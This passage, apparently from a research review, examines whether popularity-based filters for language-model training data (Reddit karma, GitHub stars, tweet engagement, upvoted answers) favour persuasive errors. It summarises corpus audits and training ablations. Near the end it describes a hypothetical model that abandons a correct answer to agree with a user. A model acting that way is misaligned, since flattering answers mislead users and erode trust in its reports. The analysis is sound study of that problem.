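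Evidence from other platforms is also mixed. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*, a study of vaccine discussions on a Taiwanese forum, found that users reposted 15.9 per cent of the threads containing true information and 10.3 per cent of those containing misinformation. The average number of reposts was almost the same, at 2.39 and 2.33. In a statistical model, threads that the researchers classed as propaganda received about twice as many reposts as true ones, while those they classed as disinformation received about half as many.

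Style may also affect the spread of true and false stories differently. According to *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, true rumours spread further when their wording was more negative, while positive wording seemed to help false ones. The earlier equation gives persuasiveness the same weight in every document, but this result suggests the weight may depend on whether the document is true.

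None of the recipes described earlier counts retweets. GPT-2's rule came closest, since a page could enter the corpus only if someone had shared it on Reddit, but news doesn't seem to spread on Reddit as it does on Twitter. *The role of the big geographic sort in online news circulation* tracked news links posted by Reddit users in the United States and found that about three quarters of the articles from reputable sites were each posted by only one user. Links that reached exactly five states took more than a year on average to do so. If false rumours get their advantage from long chains of sharing, that advantage would be much smaller on Reddit.

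### What engagement rewards

Platforms also influence the counts by deciding which posts people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this influence on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten posts that the platform's ranking algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying or retweeting. The users then answered questions about the posts without knowing in advance which set each one came from.

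The posts that the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the plain chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. When users rated how much they wanted to see the posts, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall but its political choices lower.

Milli and colleagues show that what a person engages with can differ from what they approve of. The algorithm also promotes posts that provoke a reaction, so the extra likes and retweets that follow are not just luck. The study didn't check whether the posts were accurate, so it can't show that engagement favours falsehood.

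Replies are especially hard to interpret because people often reply to disagree. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on the platform reply to posts that offend their values, and that the algorithm counts these replies as interest and shows them more such posts. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. If it is right, filters that require a minimum number of comments, such as DataComp-LM's minimum of three for Reddit threads, could favour disputed text as easily as useful text.

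Asking people what they want to see would not necessarily favour accuracy either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by users' stated preferences, the selection became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the users' political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

### Votes on unopened links

The Twitter studies are weak evidence of how people vote on Reddit, which is what mattered for GPT-2. For *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 Reddit users and recorded their clicks on the site for a year with a browser extension. The participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73 per cent of them without first opening the content or the comments.

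Habits varied a good deal. About 31 per cent of the voters opened the post before fewer than a fifth of their votes, and 17 per cent did so before at least four fifths. The participants were volunteers and may not be typical. Some had perhaps read the article elsewhere. Many Reddit posts are pictures or jokes that need no opening, so the share of votes cast without opening the post could be lower than 73 per cent for news articles.

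Even so, many of the votes behind WebText must have come from people who had seen only a headline. An error in the body of an article can't affect the vote of someone who never opened it. Accuracy can still influence these voters indirectly, through what they already know about the story or the reputation of the site, whose address Reddit displays beside the headline. Their votes would favor trusted sites and attractive headlines.

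The study is less relevant to filters that use answers rather than links. Its participants voted on comments more than four times as often as on posts, and someone who votes on a comment normally has its text on the screen. The people who voted on DataComp-LM's ELI5 answers therefore probably read them, though they may not have been able to judge them.

Glenski and colleagues also found that participants were about four times as likely to interact with the post at the top of a list as with the tenth. Votes help determine the order, so a post that takes an early lead gets more readers and more chances to gain votes.

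### One early upvote

Seeing a score can also change how people vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias*, using a site that MIT News describes as similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly selected some of 101,281 comments to receive a false upvote and others to receive a false downvote. Because of this random selection, the comments with a false upvote were on average no better than the rest.

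Muchnik and colleagues found that a false upvote on a comment made later positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final score by an average of 25 per cent. A false downvote had no comparable effect, because other users voted the comment back up. The size of the herding effect depended on the topic and on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

An answer needs a score of at least 5 to be included in DataComp-LM's ELI5 examples, so a 25 per cent increase would be enough to bring a comment with a score of 4 up to the minimum. A single vote can therefore decide whether a borderline text passes, but it matters much less for an answer with a score of several hundred. DataComp-LM also keeps only the top answer in each thread, so selection depends on the scores of the other answers too.

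Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that the final rating depends on the order of the votes. But true and false comments had the same chance of an early upvote, so the experiment, like the evidence of luck in citations, gives no reason to think herding favours falsehood.

Users tended to correct unfair downvotes, so a good comment is unlikely to disappear because of one early hostile vote. But they did not correct unearned upvotes in the same way, so a popularity filter is more likely to let in an undeserving text than to lose a deserving one.

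### Where the crowd does well

Links on Reddit provide the clearest evidence that popular sources can be reliable. *The role of the big geographic sort in online news circulation* sorted news sites into reputable, low-credibility and fake. Users in five or more states posted 6.3 per cent of the links to reputable sites, compared with 4.8 per cent for low-credibility sites and 4.2 per cent for fake-news sites.

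These differences are small. The counts imply that about 92 per cent of all the news links went to reputable sites, compared with 94 per cent of the links that had reached five states or more. A filter that kept only these widely posted links would have reduced the share from low-credibility and fake-news sites from nearly 8 per cent to about 6, a fall of roughly a quarter. This isn't a direct test of karma, because the number of states is not a count of votes and a reputable site can publish a mistaken article. But it compares the kept links with the whole pool, which most studies of popularity don't do, and the result favours filtering by popularity.

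Crowds can also judge individual claims when a site asks them about accuracy. On X, users can attach a community note to a misleading post, and the note becomes public if enough other users find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compared posts that received a note with estimates of how they would have spread without one. The notes substantially reduced later engagement. People who were spreading a false post, or would have, evidently cared about its accuracy once someone pointed out the problem.

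A filter that used total likes would capture only part of this correction, because a post may have collected most of its likes before the note appeared, and the note doesn't remove them. The notes themselves might be a better signal than the likes, because the people who write and rate them are judging accuracy.

Voters are also likely to judge more accurately when they can test what they vote on. A programmer can run the code in an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programming, and see whether it works. But code can produce the right output and still contain a security hole, so votes may be a fair guide to whether code works but a poor guide to whether it is safe.

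### Why developers give stars

In *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked developers who had most recently starred projects among GitHub's 5,000 most popular why they had done so, and 791 replied. Respondents could give more than one reason. About 53 per cent said they liked the project, 51 per cent wanted to find it again and 37 per cent had used it or were using it.

Only the last of these reasons requires experience with the code. One respondent had starred a project "because it looks nice", and another meant to try the project later. Code contains few factual claims, but a project's description contains claims about what the code does, and most respondents didn't mention testing those claims.

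Borges and Valente found that about 73 per cent of survey respondents considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, so a project with many stars can attract more users and then more stars. They also found that promotion on social media was important for gaining stars, and warned that selecting by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones.

In *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies*, Dabic, Aghajani and Bavota (2021) present a search tool covering 735,669 projects, all with at least 10 stars. They acknowledge that stars are a poor proxy for quality, but they needed to keep the collection manageable. Although 10 stars seems a low threshold, fewer than 5 per cent of Java projects reach it. It excludes many abandoned exercises, but presumably also sound code that its developers never advertised.

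### Bought stars

Some GitHub projects have fake stars. Merchants sell them, usually in batches of at least 50, and groups of users trade them. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that suggest fake stars.

1. An account stars a single project, does almost nothing else and then goes quiet.
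2. A group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within short periods. The researchers looked for groups covering at least ten projects, each of which gained 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days.

Legitimate users can match either pattern by accident, and merchants' accounts sometimes star famous projects as cover. The researchers therefore looked for projects that had gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, with these making up most of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than a tenth of the project's total stars. The search found 6 million suspected fake stars, and these criteria left 18,617 projects that had probably run a fake-star campaign.

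Nobody can confirm from public records that a star was bought, but two checks support the method. It detected 81 per cent of the projects in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, about 90 per cent of the projects it identified had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1 per cent of all stars in a month. Yet in July 2024, nearly 17 per cent of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a fake star campaign. Both can be true because most buyers are small projects. Fifty extra stars can lift an unknown project past a filter's threshold, though they make no difference to one that already has 20,000.

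The worst cases fit the concern about persuasive falsehoods. One project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected to be fake. Its description suggested a blockchain application, but the program stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. He and colleagues infer from the names of the deleted projects that most were similar malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or trading bots.

How much of this material would enter a training corpus depends on when the builder collects the code. About 84 per cent of the projects with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a copy of GitHub made months later would miss many of them. The deception also has limited success with real users. Only 78 of the projects appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page, although those records cover just five programming languages. Bought stars helped attract real ones for less than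 two months, and after that they were a disadvantage.

### The news in OpenWebText

Researchers can also examine the text that a popularity filter keeps. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) counted the sources in OpenWebText, the public copy of GPT-2's corpus, and found that established news outlets supplied the most documents. The BBC and *The Guardian* each supplied about 1.5 per cent, followed by *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and Reuters. The *Daily Mail* was also among the ten largest sources.

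One per cent of the corpus's 311,000 sites supplied three quarters of its documents. The researchers describe mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the corpus, but their list of sources doesn't establish that. The ten largest sites together supplied only about 11 per cent of the documents, and the most common sites also included blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news.

This concentration probably helps accuracy. Large news organisations employ editors and publish corrections, so a rule that favours their pages benefits from some of that checking even if voters do none. The benefit comes from the choice of site, and a site's most upvoted articles may not be its most accurate.

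Gehman and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, matched pages in the same corpus to a published list that rates news outlets for factual reliability. They found fewer pages from low-reliability outlets than from more reliable ones. At least 12 per cent (272,000) of the rated documents that appeared in both OpenWebText and GPT-2's own corpus came from outlets of low or mixed reliability.

The ratings behind that figure apply to outlets rather than pages, and an outlet of mixed reliability may publish mostly accurate articles, so the figure is not the share of news that is false. Gehman and colleagues had no unfiltered sample for comparison, so they couldn't show whether the karma rule raised or lowered it. The figure of nearly 8 per cent for all news links on Reddit can't serve as that comparison because it uses different categories.

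They also traced at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3 per cent, to links shared in forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. GPT-2's corpus contained at least 40,000 documents that users had shared in one of these forums, which was devoted to Donald Trump. Many of these documents could be ordinary news articles, and users may have shared the same links in other forums. But a link can easily reach a score of 3 in a forum of like-minded people, and that score shows only that a few of them approved.

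### An audit of the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues also rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as good examples and random Common Crawl pages as bad ones. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The ratings came from the same list that Gehman and colleagues used.

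The two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two groups at the cutoff where the shares scoring below it differ most, showed no significant difference (p = 0.085).

The study was large enough that its non-significant result suggests only a small gap between articles from reliable outlets and the others. With samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about 2 percentage points. For example, if a cutoff kept 60 per cent of the articles from reliable outlets, it would have kept between about 58 and 62 per cent of the others. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because articles from the same outlet resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated articles.

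This is evidence that the classifier's scores don't depend on reliability. If it selected for falsehood, articles from unreliable outlets would have scored noticeably higher. A filter that ignores reliability roughly preserves the ratio of reliable to unreliable news, so it fails to improve that ratio but doesn't worsen it. It can still increase the amount of unreliable news in the corpus if it scores news in general above other kinds of page.

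Reddit's voters also can't be the only cause of this result, because two thirds of the good examples came from Wikipedia and books. Wikipedia's editors are expected to cite references, but including their articles gave the classifier no noticeable ability to recognise reliable news. This is unsurprising because the classifier scores a page by its words, and a reliable outlet and an unreliable one can report on the same election in much the same vocabulary.

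Topic and length, by contrast, had large effects. Gururangan and colleagues measured these effects on 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, not on the professional news articles. Compared with pieces about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added about 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5.

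The classifier was not very good at recognising skilful writing either. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the subject of the essay mattered far more. It gave especially high scores to essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. It also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama lower than fan fiction.

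Examiners' marks measure persuasiveness imperfectly because they also reflect grammar and vocabulary. Still, if the filter strongly selected for persuasive writing, essays with higher marks should have gained more than they did. It seems to have selected for the subjects and impersonal tone of published articles. That tone may make a text sound authoritative, but unreliable news sites can adopt it as easily as reliable ones.

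The audit provides less evidence about the DataComp-LM classifier, which was trained on ELI5 answers and instructions written by language models. Its scores might depend just as little on the reliability of news outlets but still depend strongly on how a text explains things. A suitable test would use pairs of explanations that match in topic, length and tone but differ in accuracy, such as a correct and an incorrect explanation of how wings produce lift.

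## What happens to a model trained on popular data?

A filter's effect on a corpus isn't enough to predict its effect on a model. A filter that leaves more accurate text can make a model worse if that text is also less varied. A filter can also improve a model without making the text more accurate, by selecting text that is easier to learn from. Researchers can test a filter's effect on a model directly with an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed.

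Researchers have tested selecting training data by GitHub stars, engagement with tweets, and similarity to upvoted explanations. Models trained on starred code wrote working programs less often, and models trained further on popular tweets reasoned worse. But filtering with a classifier trained partly on upvoted answers produced better models than the alternatives did. None of these experiments was designed to measure truthfulness, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

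### Code from starred projects

Code is a good place to start because a computer can check whether it works. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular projects contain better code to learn from. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on Python, Java and JavaScript files. Their baseline corpus held 268 gigabytes of code after basic cleaning. A second corpus kept only the files from projects with at least 5 stars, and three more each used a different filter, such as a minimum share of comments. Every model had the same design and was trained on 118 billion tokens.

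The star filter cut the corpus by 69 per cent, to 83 gigabytes. More than 40 per cent of the files came from projects with no stars, so requiring even one star accounted for most of the loss. A minimum of 10 stars would have removed only another 5 per cent.

The researchers gave the models descriptions of short functions from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP, had them write the code and ran hidden tests on it. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does. In a separate exercise, the researchers removed one line from a working solution and counted how often a model restored it exactly. The table gives percentages for the baseline model, then for the star-filtered model.

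| Test | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 10 → 8 | 12 → 8 | 12 → 10 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 | 36 → 31 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 23 → 18 | 25 → 19 | 27 → 24 |
| MBPP, pass@100 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 | 67 → 63 |
| Missing line | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 | 42 → 37 |

The star-filtered model did worse in all 15 comparisons. Pass@100 fell by 3 to 5 points and line filling by 4 to 10. The paper's text gives 3 to 6 and 5 to 11, presumably from unrounded scores. The falls in pass@1 were small in absolute terms but were 11 to 33 per cent of the baseline score, which matters because a user who asks for code usually gets one attempt. The other three filters had modest effects, and many were positive.

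### Less code or different code?

A model trained on 118 billion tokens sees the same files more often if its corpus is smaller. If a token averages about three characters, the baseline corpus held about 90 billion tokens, and its model went through it 1.3 times. The star-filtered corpus held about 28 billion, and its model went through it more than four times. Models generally learn less from repeated text than from new text, so the filter might have done harm just by leaving too little code.

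Ben Allal and colleagues tested the models throughout training, and the star-filtered model fell behind early on the Python problems. At that stage, neither model had repeated much of its data, so both had trained on about the same amount of fresh code, and the gap must have come mainly from the kind of code. Repetition may have widened the gap later, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the final gap each cause accounts for.

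The filter also changed the mix of languages. JavaScript's share fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could explain part of why the model got worse at JavaScript. But the model also got worse at Python and Java, even though Python's share rose from 28 to 32 per cent and Java's from 41 to 43.

One possible reason a model would learn less from popular code is that the tests require short, self-contained functions, much like the exercises that learners upload and few people star. A star filter would then remove the code that most resembles the tests. Popular projects might still be better written on average, and a model trained on them might do better at extending a large program, which these tests don't cover.

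The star-filtered model did do well at one task, describing Python functions in words. It scored 18.04 for overlap with the programmers' own descriptions, against 17.67 for the baseline. Ben Allal and colleagues point to the larger share of Python in its training data, and their figures fit that explanation. The models trained on the three corpora with 28 or 29 per cent Python all scored about 17.65, the one trained on 30 per cent scored 17.81, and the star-filtered one, with 32 per cent, scored highest. So the higher score may not mean that popular code teaches a model to present code better than to write it.

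### Later tests of stars

*OpenCoder* (2024), a report on a family of open code models, describes a second experiment with the same threshold. The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on their original code and one on code from projects with at least 5 stars. The model trained on the original code again did better, although the star-filtered model had the lower training loss, meaning it predicted its own training text more accurately.

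The researchers suspect that starred code is of higher quality but less diverse. A plot that places similar files close together shows that the star filter changed the distribution of the code. The lower loss is weak evidence of quality, though, because each model was predicting a different corpus, and code that follows the same few conventions is easy to predict even if it is bad.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, contains some evidence in favor of popularity filters. Its builders compared two sets of rules for cleaning code. Adding the second set, which drops projects with few or no stars, made models better at predicting code and improved their results on other tests. But that set also removes files with too few or too many comments and web pages with little visible text. Since the builders tested the rules together, the star rule may have helped,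 done nothing or done harm that the other rules outweighed.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a newer corpus that filters code by quality grades from a language model instead of by stars, much as FineWeb-Edu filters web pages. The filter removed only about the worst tenth of the GitHub code collected. That loses much less variety than removing two thirds of the corpus, so even if this filter works better than a star threshold, the improvement could come as much from removing less code as from measuring quality more accurately.

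In these experiments, passing tests is a fair stand-in for truth. The star filter made the models produce correct code less often, an effect that no audit of a corpus could show. This doesn't mean that starred projects contain more faulty code, because neither ablation measured faults in the training files. A loss of variety would explain the results even if the starred code had fewer faults.

### A diet of popular tweets

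The experiment most relevant to the worry about engagement is in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took four fully trained language models and trained them further on Twitter posts. They then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

The researchers started from a million public posts and defined a post's popularity as its total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, which only about 3 per cent of posts reach. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. Such posts are so rare that the researchers found only 1.22 million tokens of them, so they cut the junk set to the same size. They trained each model on its set three times.

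They also mixed the two sets in different proportions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult multiple-choice questions about school science, which the model answered either directly or after a prompt to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench measures how far a model goes along with harmful requests, so a high score is bad.

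| Share of junk | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% | No tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, direct | 46.2 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| RULER | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 93.9 |
| AdvBench (risk) | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 61.4 |

Results generally worsened as the share of junk rose, so the difference between 0 and 100 per cent junk is unlikely to be an accident. But a mixture with 20 per cent junk was hardly worse than one with none. That result may be more useful than the dramatic one at 100 per cent to a developer who wants to know whether some popular trivia will spoil a large and varied corpus.

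Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. Its step-by-step score on ARC-Challenge was 15 points lower after training on pure junk than after training on pure control data. The other three models, all from the Qwen family, scored between 4 and 7 points lower.

### Separating popularity from length

The junk posts were both popular and short, and either trait could have caused the damage. Xing and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons on Llama. In one they chose posts by popularity alone, comparing those above 500 with those at zero, and in the other they chose posts by length alone.

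Popularity had a larger effect than post length on reasoning, but length had the larger effect on the other tests. On step-by-step ARC-Challenge, the model trained on popular posts scored 54.1 and the one trained on ignored posts scored 70.7. That gap was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 between models trained on short and long posts. On RULER, the popularity gap was 13.7 points (70.2 against 83.9) and the length gap was 16.9. Training on popular posts raised the AdvBench risk score by 6.4 points, while training on short posts raised it by 28.6.

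The popular posts do not appear to have been shorter, judging by the paper's figures for the whole collection. Posts with a popularity above 500 make up 2.84 per cent of the posts and 2.86 per cent of the tokens, so they are of about average length. Posts with a popularity of zero make up 42.7 per cent of the posts but 39.0 per cent of the tokens. The popular posts were therefore about a tenth longer than the ignored ones, so something other than shortness must have hurt the model's reasoning.

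It is less clear what that was. The short, popular posts contained more anger, more negative sentiment and more uses of "I" than the long, ignored ones. Their vocabulary was no poorer, and they repeated each other less, with 5 per cent being exact duplicates compared with 14 per cent of the long, ignored posts. But the two groups differed in length as well as popularity, so these comparisons can't separate the two. The researchers suggest the differences in tone as possible causes but haven't tested them.

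### Popular tweets against ordinary ones

A random sample from the same pool is a fairer comparison for popular posts than a set of unpopular ones, because a corpus builder doesn't choose between those two extremes. In the paper's appendix, Llama scored 66.8 on step-by-step ARC-Challenge and 76.4 on RULER after training on randomly chosen tweets.

Assuming the runs are comparable, training on popular posts lowered the reasoning score by 12.7 points and the RULER score by 6.2 points relative to training on random tweets. The drop in reasoning is still large, but the drop on RULER is less than half as large as in the comparison with ignored posts.

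The risk scores in this comparison are hard to explain. Training on random tweets gave a score of 83.1, worse than training on popular tweets (71.2) or ignored ones (64.8). Either moderately popular tweets are unusually harmful, or the measure varies a lot between training runs. I would not read much into small differences in these scores.

Llama's step-by-step score fell to 66.6 after continued training on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, about the same as after random tweets. So roughly half of the 20 points that Llama lost on the junk came from the continued training itself. On RULER, the web pages did little harm (90.3), so the tweets themselves caused the harm there.

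### Skipped reasoning

A model can get a science question wrong because it has learned something false or because it skips reasoning. Xing and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by type, and most involved skipped reasoning. After training on junk data, Llama gave no reasoning at all in about three quarters of its wrong answers.

The researchers also compared this model with one trained on posts chosen only for being short. The short-post model got 402 questions wrong, and 33.3 per cent of those answers contained a factual error. The model trained on short and popular posts got 501 wrong, but only 11.8 per cent of those answers contained one. The drop is partly automatic, because adding popularity made Llama skip its reasoning more often, and an answer without reasoning has no stated facts to get wrong. Among the wrong answers that did include reasoning, 47 per cent contained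 a factual error for both models, so adding popularity didn't make the remaining reasoning any less factual.

This is some evidence against the idea that popular posts gave the model false beliefs. The posts taught it to answer in the style of a tweet. That habit was hard to remove. Even with ten times as much instruction tuning, the model's step-by-step score was still 17 points below that of the model trained without tweets.

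### Sensational posts

Xing and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that comes closer to testing the difference between persuasive and reliable text. This time, a language model sorted the tweets by content. Tweets counted as junk if they contained conspiracy theories, exaggerated or unsupported claims, clickbait or shallow boasting, while the control tweets were supposed to be accurate, well sourced and thoughtful. Human annotators agreed with the sorting 76 per cent of the time.

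Sensational posts did less harm than short, popular ones. Llama's step-by-step score was 67.7 after training on the sensational junk and 76.6 after training on control posts, and replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts eliminated the difference. For the three Qwen models, the difference was under 3 points. The researchers say their analysis can't isolate the effect of misinformation. Claims are hard to verify from a single tweet, and much of the junk was merely vapid.

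Neither version tested truthfulness or honesty, in the main results or the appendix. The closest measure is a personality test that presents a model with everyday situations and a choice of responses. One trait it scores is Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people. Compared with training on long, ignored posts, training on short, popular ones raised this score in two of the four models and lowered it in the other two. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 39.7 to 75.7, but the scores of two of the Qwen models stayed below 3.

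### From tweets to a training corpus

None of the filters described earlier closely resembles the one used to select this training data. GPT-2's rule required 3 karma rather than 500 reactions, and it selected web pages that are far longer than a tweet. Corpus builders also train new models on trillions of tokens of mixed text, whereas Xing and colleagues further trained a finished model on one kind of text.

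The size of the damage depended on the learning rate, which sets how much the model is adjusted at each step of training. With a rate ten times smaller, the RULER gap between junk and control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. The gap on direct ARC-Challenge questions only fell from 4.6 points to 4.1, although the model also learned less from the tweets at that rate. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 5 points on the same questions after training on junk, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

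*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) uses the tweets to test a new method for estimating which training examples help a model. It mixes 5,000 control examples with 45,000 junk ones and has several methods choose 5,000 to train on. Control examples made up 87.6 per cent of the new method's selection, compared with 65.1 per cent of a rival's. This shows that software can tell the two sets apart without seeing any likes. It doesn't test popularity again, because the two sets still differ in length and form.

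### A classifier that learned from upvoted answers

The best evidence in favour of popular text comes from DataComp-LM, whose classifier learned from upvoted ELI5 explanations and from instructions written by language models. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on pages selected by different classifiers. The classifiers had the same design, kept the same share of pages, and differed only in the examples of good text they learned from. The researchers scored the models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, and on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores about 25.

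| Good examples | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 and written instructions | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (upvoted links) | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |

Filtering with the winning classifier raised the model's CORE score by 2.7 points compared with using no classifier. With better training settings, the gain grew to 4.4 points on CORE and nearly 13 on MMLU. In a trial with smaller models, the classifier also beat other kinds of methods, including asking a language model whether each page would be useful for training.

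The last two rows of the table show that the classifier trained on OpenWebText2 did worse than no classifier, and the one trained on Wikipedia did nearly as badly. OpenWebText2 is the purest popularity signal in the comparison, since every page in it comes from an upvoted link, while Wikipedia isn't assembled by upvotes. One set of upvoted text helped and another hurt, so votes can't explain the difference. The question-and-answer form of the most successful training examples probably mattered more.

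Even so, the result counts against a strong version of the worry. If highly voted explanations were so full of attractive errors that resembling them was a sign of bad text, this classifier should have produced a worse model. The result also held at larger scale. After training on 280 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8 on MMLU, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3. The two corpora differ in other ways, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

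Variety seems to matter here as it did for code. In Li and colleagues' PageRank test, a model trained on any one fifth of the ranking, including the least linked pages, scored lower than a model trained on a sample from all five. The differences are under 2 points, but they suggest that a narrow slice of the web can be worse training data than a broader mix, whether its pages are heavily or rarely linked.

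People are also bad at predicting which text will help. Li and colleagues asked 16 researchers and students to judge about 500 pages, then checked how well each filter agreed with them. The filter that agreed best produced a model with a CORE score of about 28.5, while several that agreed less well produced models that scored above 31. So a page that improves a model's test results is not necessarily one that careful readers would call good, let alone accurate.

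### What exam questions can reveal about persuasion

Knowledge benchmarks partly test whether a model has learned the truth. A model that had learned many falsehoods about medicine or astronomy would do badly on exams in those subjects, and the models trained on DCLM-Baseline did well. But Mohri and colleagues found that the web is already mostly accurate on textbook subjects, and exam writers tend to avoid the disputed topics where persuasive errors are more likely to persist.

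A multiple-choice question about wings can show that a model has learned the rejoining-air myth only if that myth is one of the options, and most exam questions don't include a popular myth. Suppose that 20 questions in a test of 1,000 do. A filter might raise a model's accuracy on the other 980 from 50 to 55 per cent and cut it on those 20 from 50 to 20 per cent. The total score would then rise from 50 to 54.3 per cent, even though the model had become much more likely to repeat a myth.

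One task in DataComp-LM's full set of 53 has 219 questions that test whether models can tell popular misconceptions from the truth. A 20-point fall on that task would lower the overall average by less than 0.4 points. That would be easy to miss, since the averages for the different sets of good examples range from 18.7 to 21.4.

A multiple-choice test also helps the model by including the correct answer among the options. When a person asks a chatbot why wings produce lift, the model has to write its own explanation, and it may give the familiar one even if it would have picked the right answer from a list.

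## Does persuasive but unreliable text make a model less honest?

Training on text full of attractive errors can make a model's answers less true without making the model dishonest. A dishonest model gives answers that contradict its internal evidence or hide how weak that evidence is. Studies of popular misconceptions suggest that models pick up errors from their training text. Most of the evidence for dishonesty comes from a different practice, training models to give answers that people like.

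### One question answered three ways

Suppose someone asks three models why wings produce lift, and mentions that a teacher said it's because the air has to rejoin behind the wing. All three models reply that the teacher is right.

Nearly all the pages the first model learned from gave this account. The model gives the same answer whoever asks, and nothing in its internal state favours a different one. This is a sincere mistake, and training the model on better text about flight would correct it.

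The second model learned from pages that disagreed, so its internal evidence is divided. If asked the same question a hundred times, it might give the teacher's account 40 times and two other accounts 35 and 25 times. But it learned to write from authors who sounded certain, so it states whichever account it produces as fact, without expressing the uncertainty that honesty requires it to show.

The third model explains lift correctly when nobody mentions the teacher. It drops the correct explanation when the user states an opinion, because its training rewarded answers that users liked. This is dishonest in the fullest sense. More accurate text about flight might not help, since the model can already give the right answer.

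Researchers can't tell from a single reply which kind of model wrote it. To find out, they can repeat the question, ask it without the user's opinion, or apply a probe (a simple classifier) to the model's internal activations.

### Errors that the training text makes likely

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. The paper contrasts this with ordinary incompetence, as when GPT-3 answered 14,812 for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer errors of incompetence but more imitative falsehoods, because it also gets better at predicting the superstitions in the text.

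Their test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that a mirror is glass that reflects light and that you can't see anything in a smashed one, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

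Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected GPT-3 to get wrong, and for about half of the test they discarded any question that it consistently answered correctly. The 58 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-3 was truthful in ordinary use.

Three of the four model families tested were trained on corpora selected partly by Reddit votes: GPT-2, GPT-3, and a family trained on the Pile. That fits the worry about popular text, but none of these models was compared with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text, which presumably contains the same superstitions.

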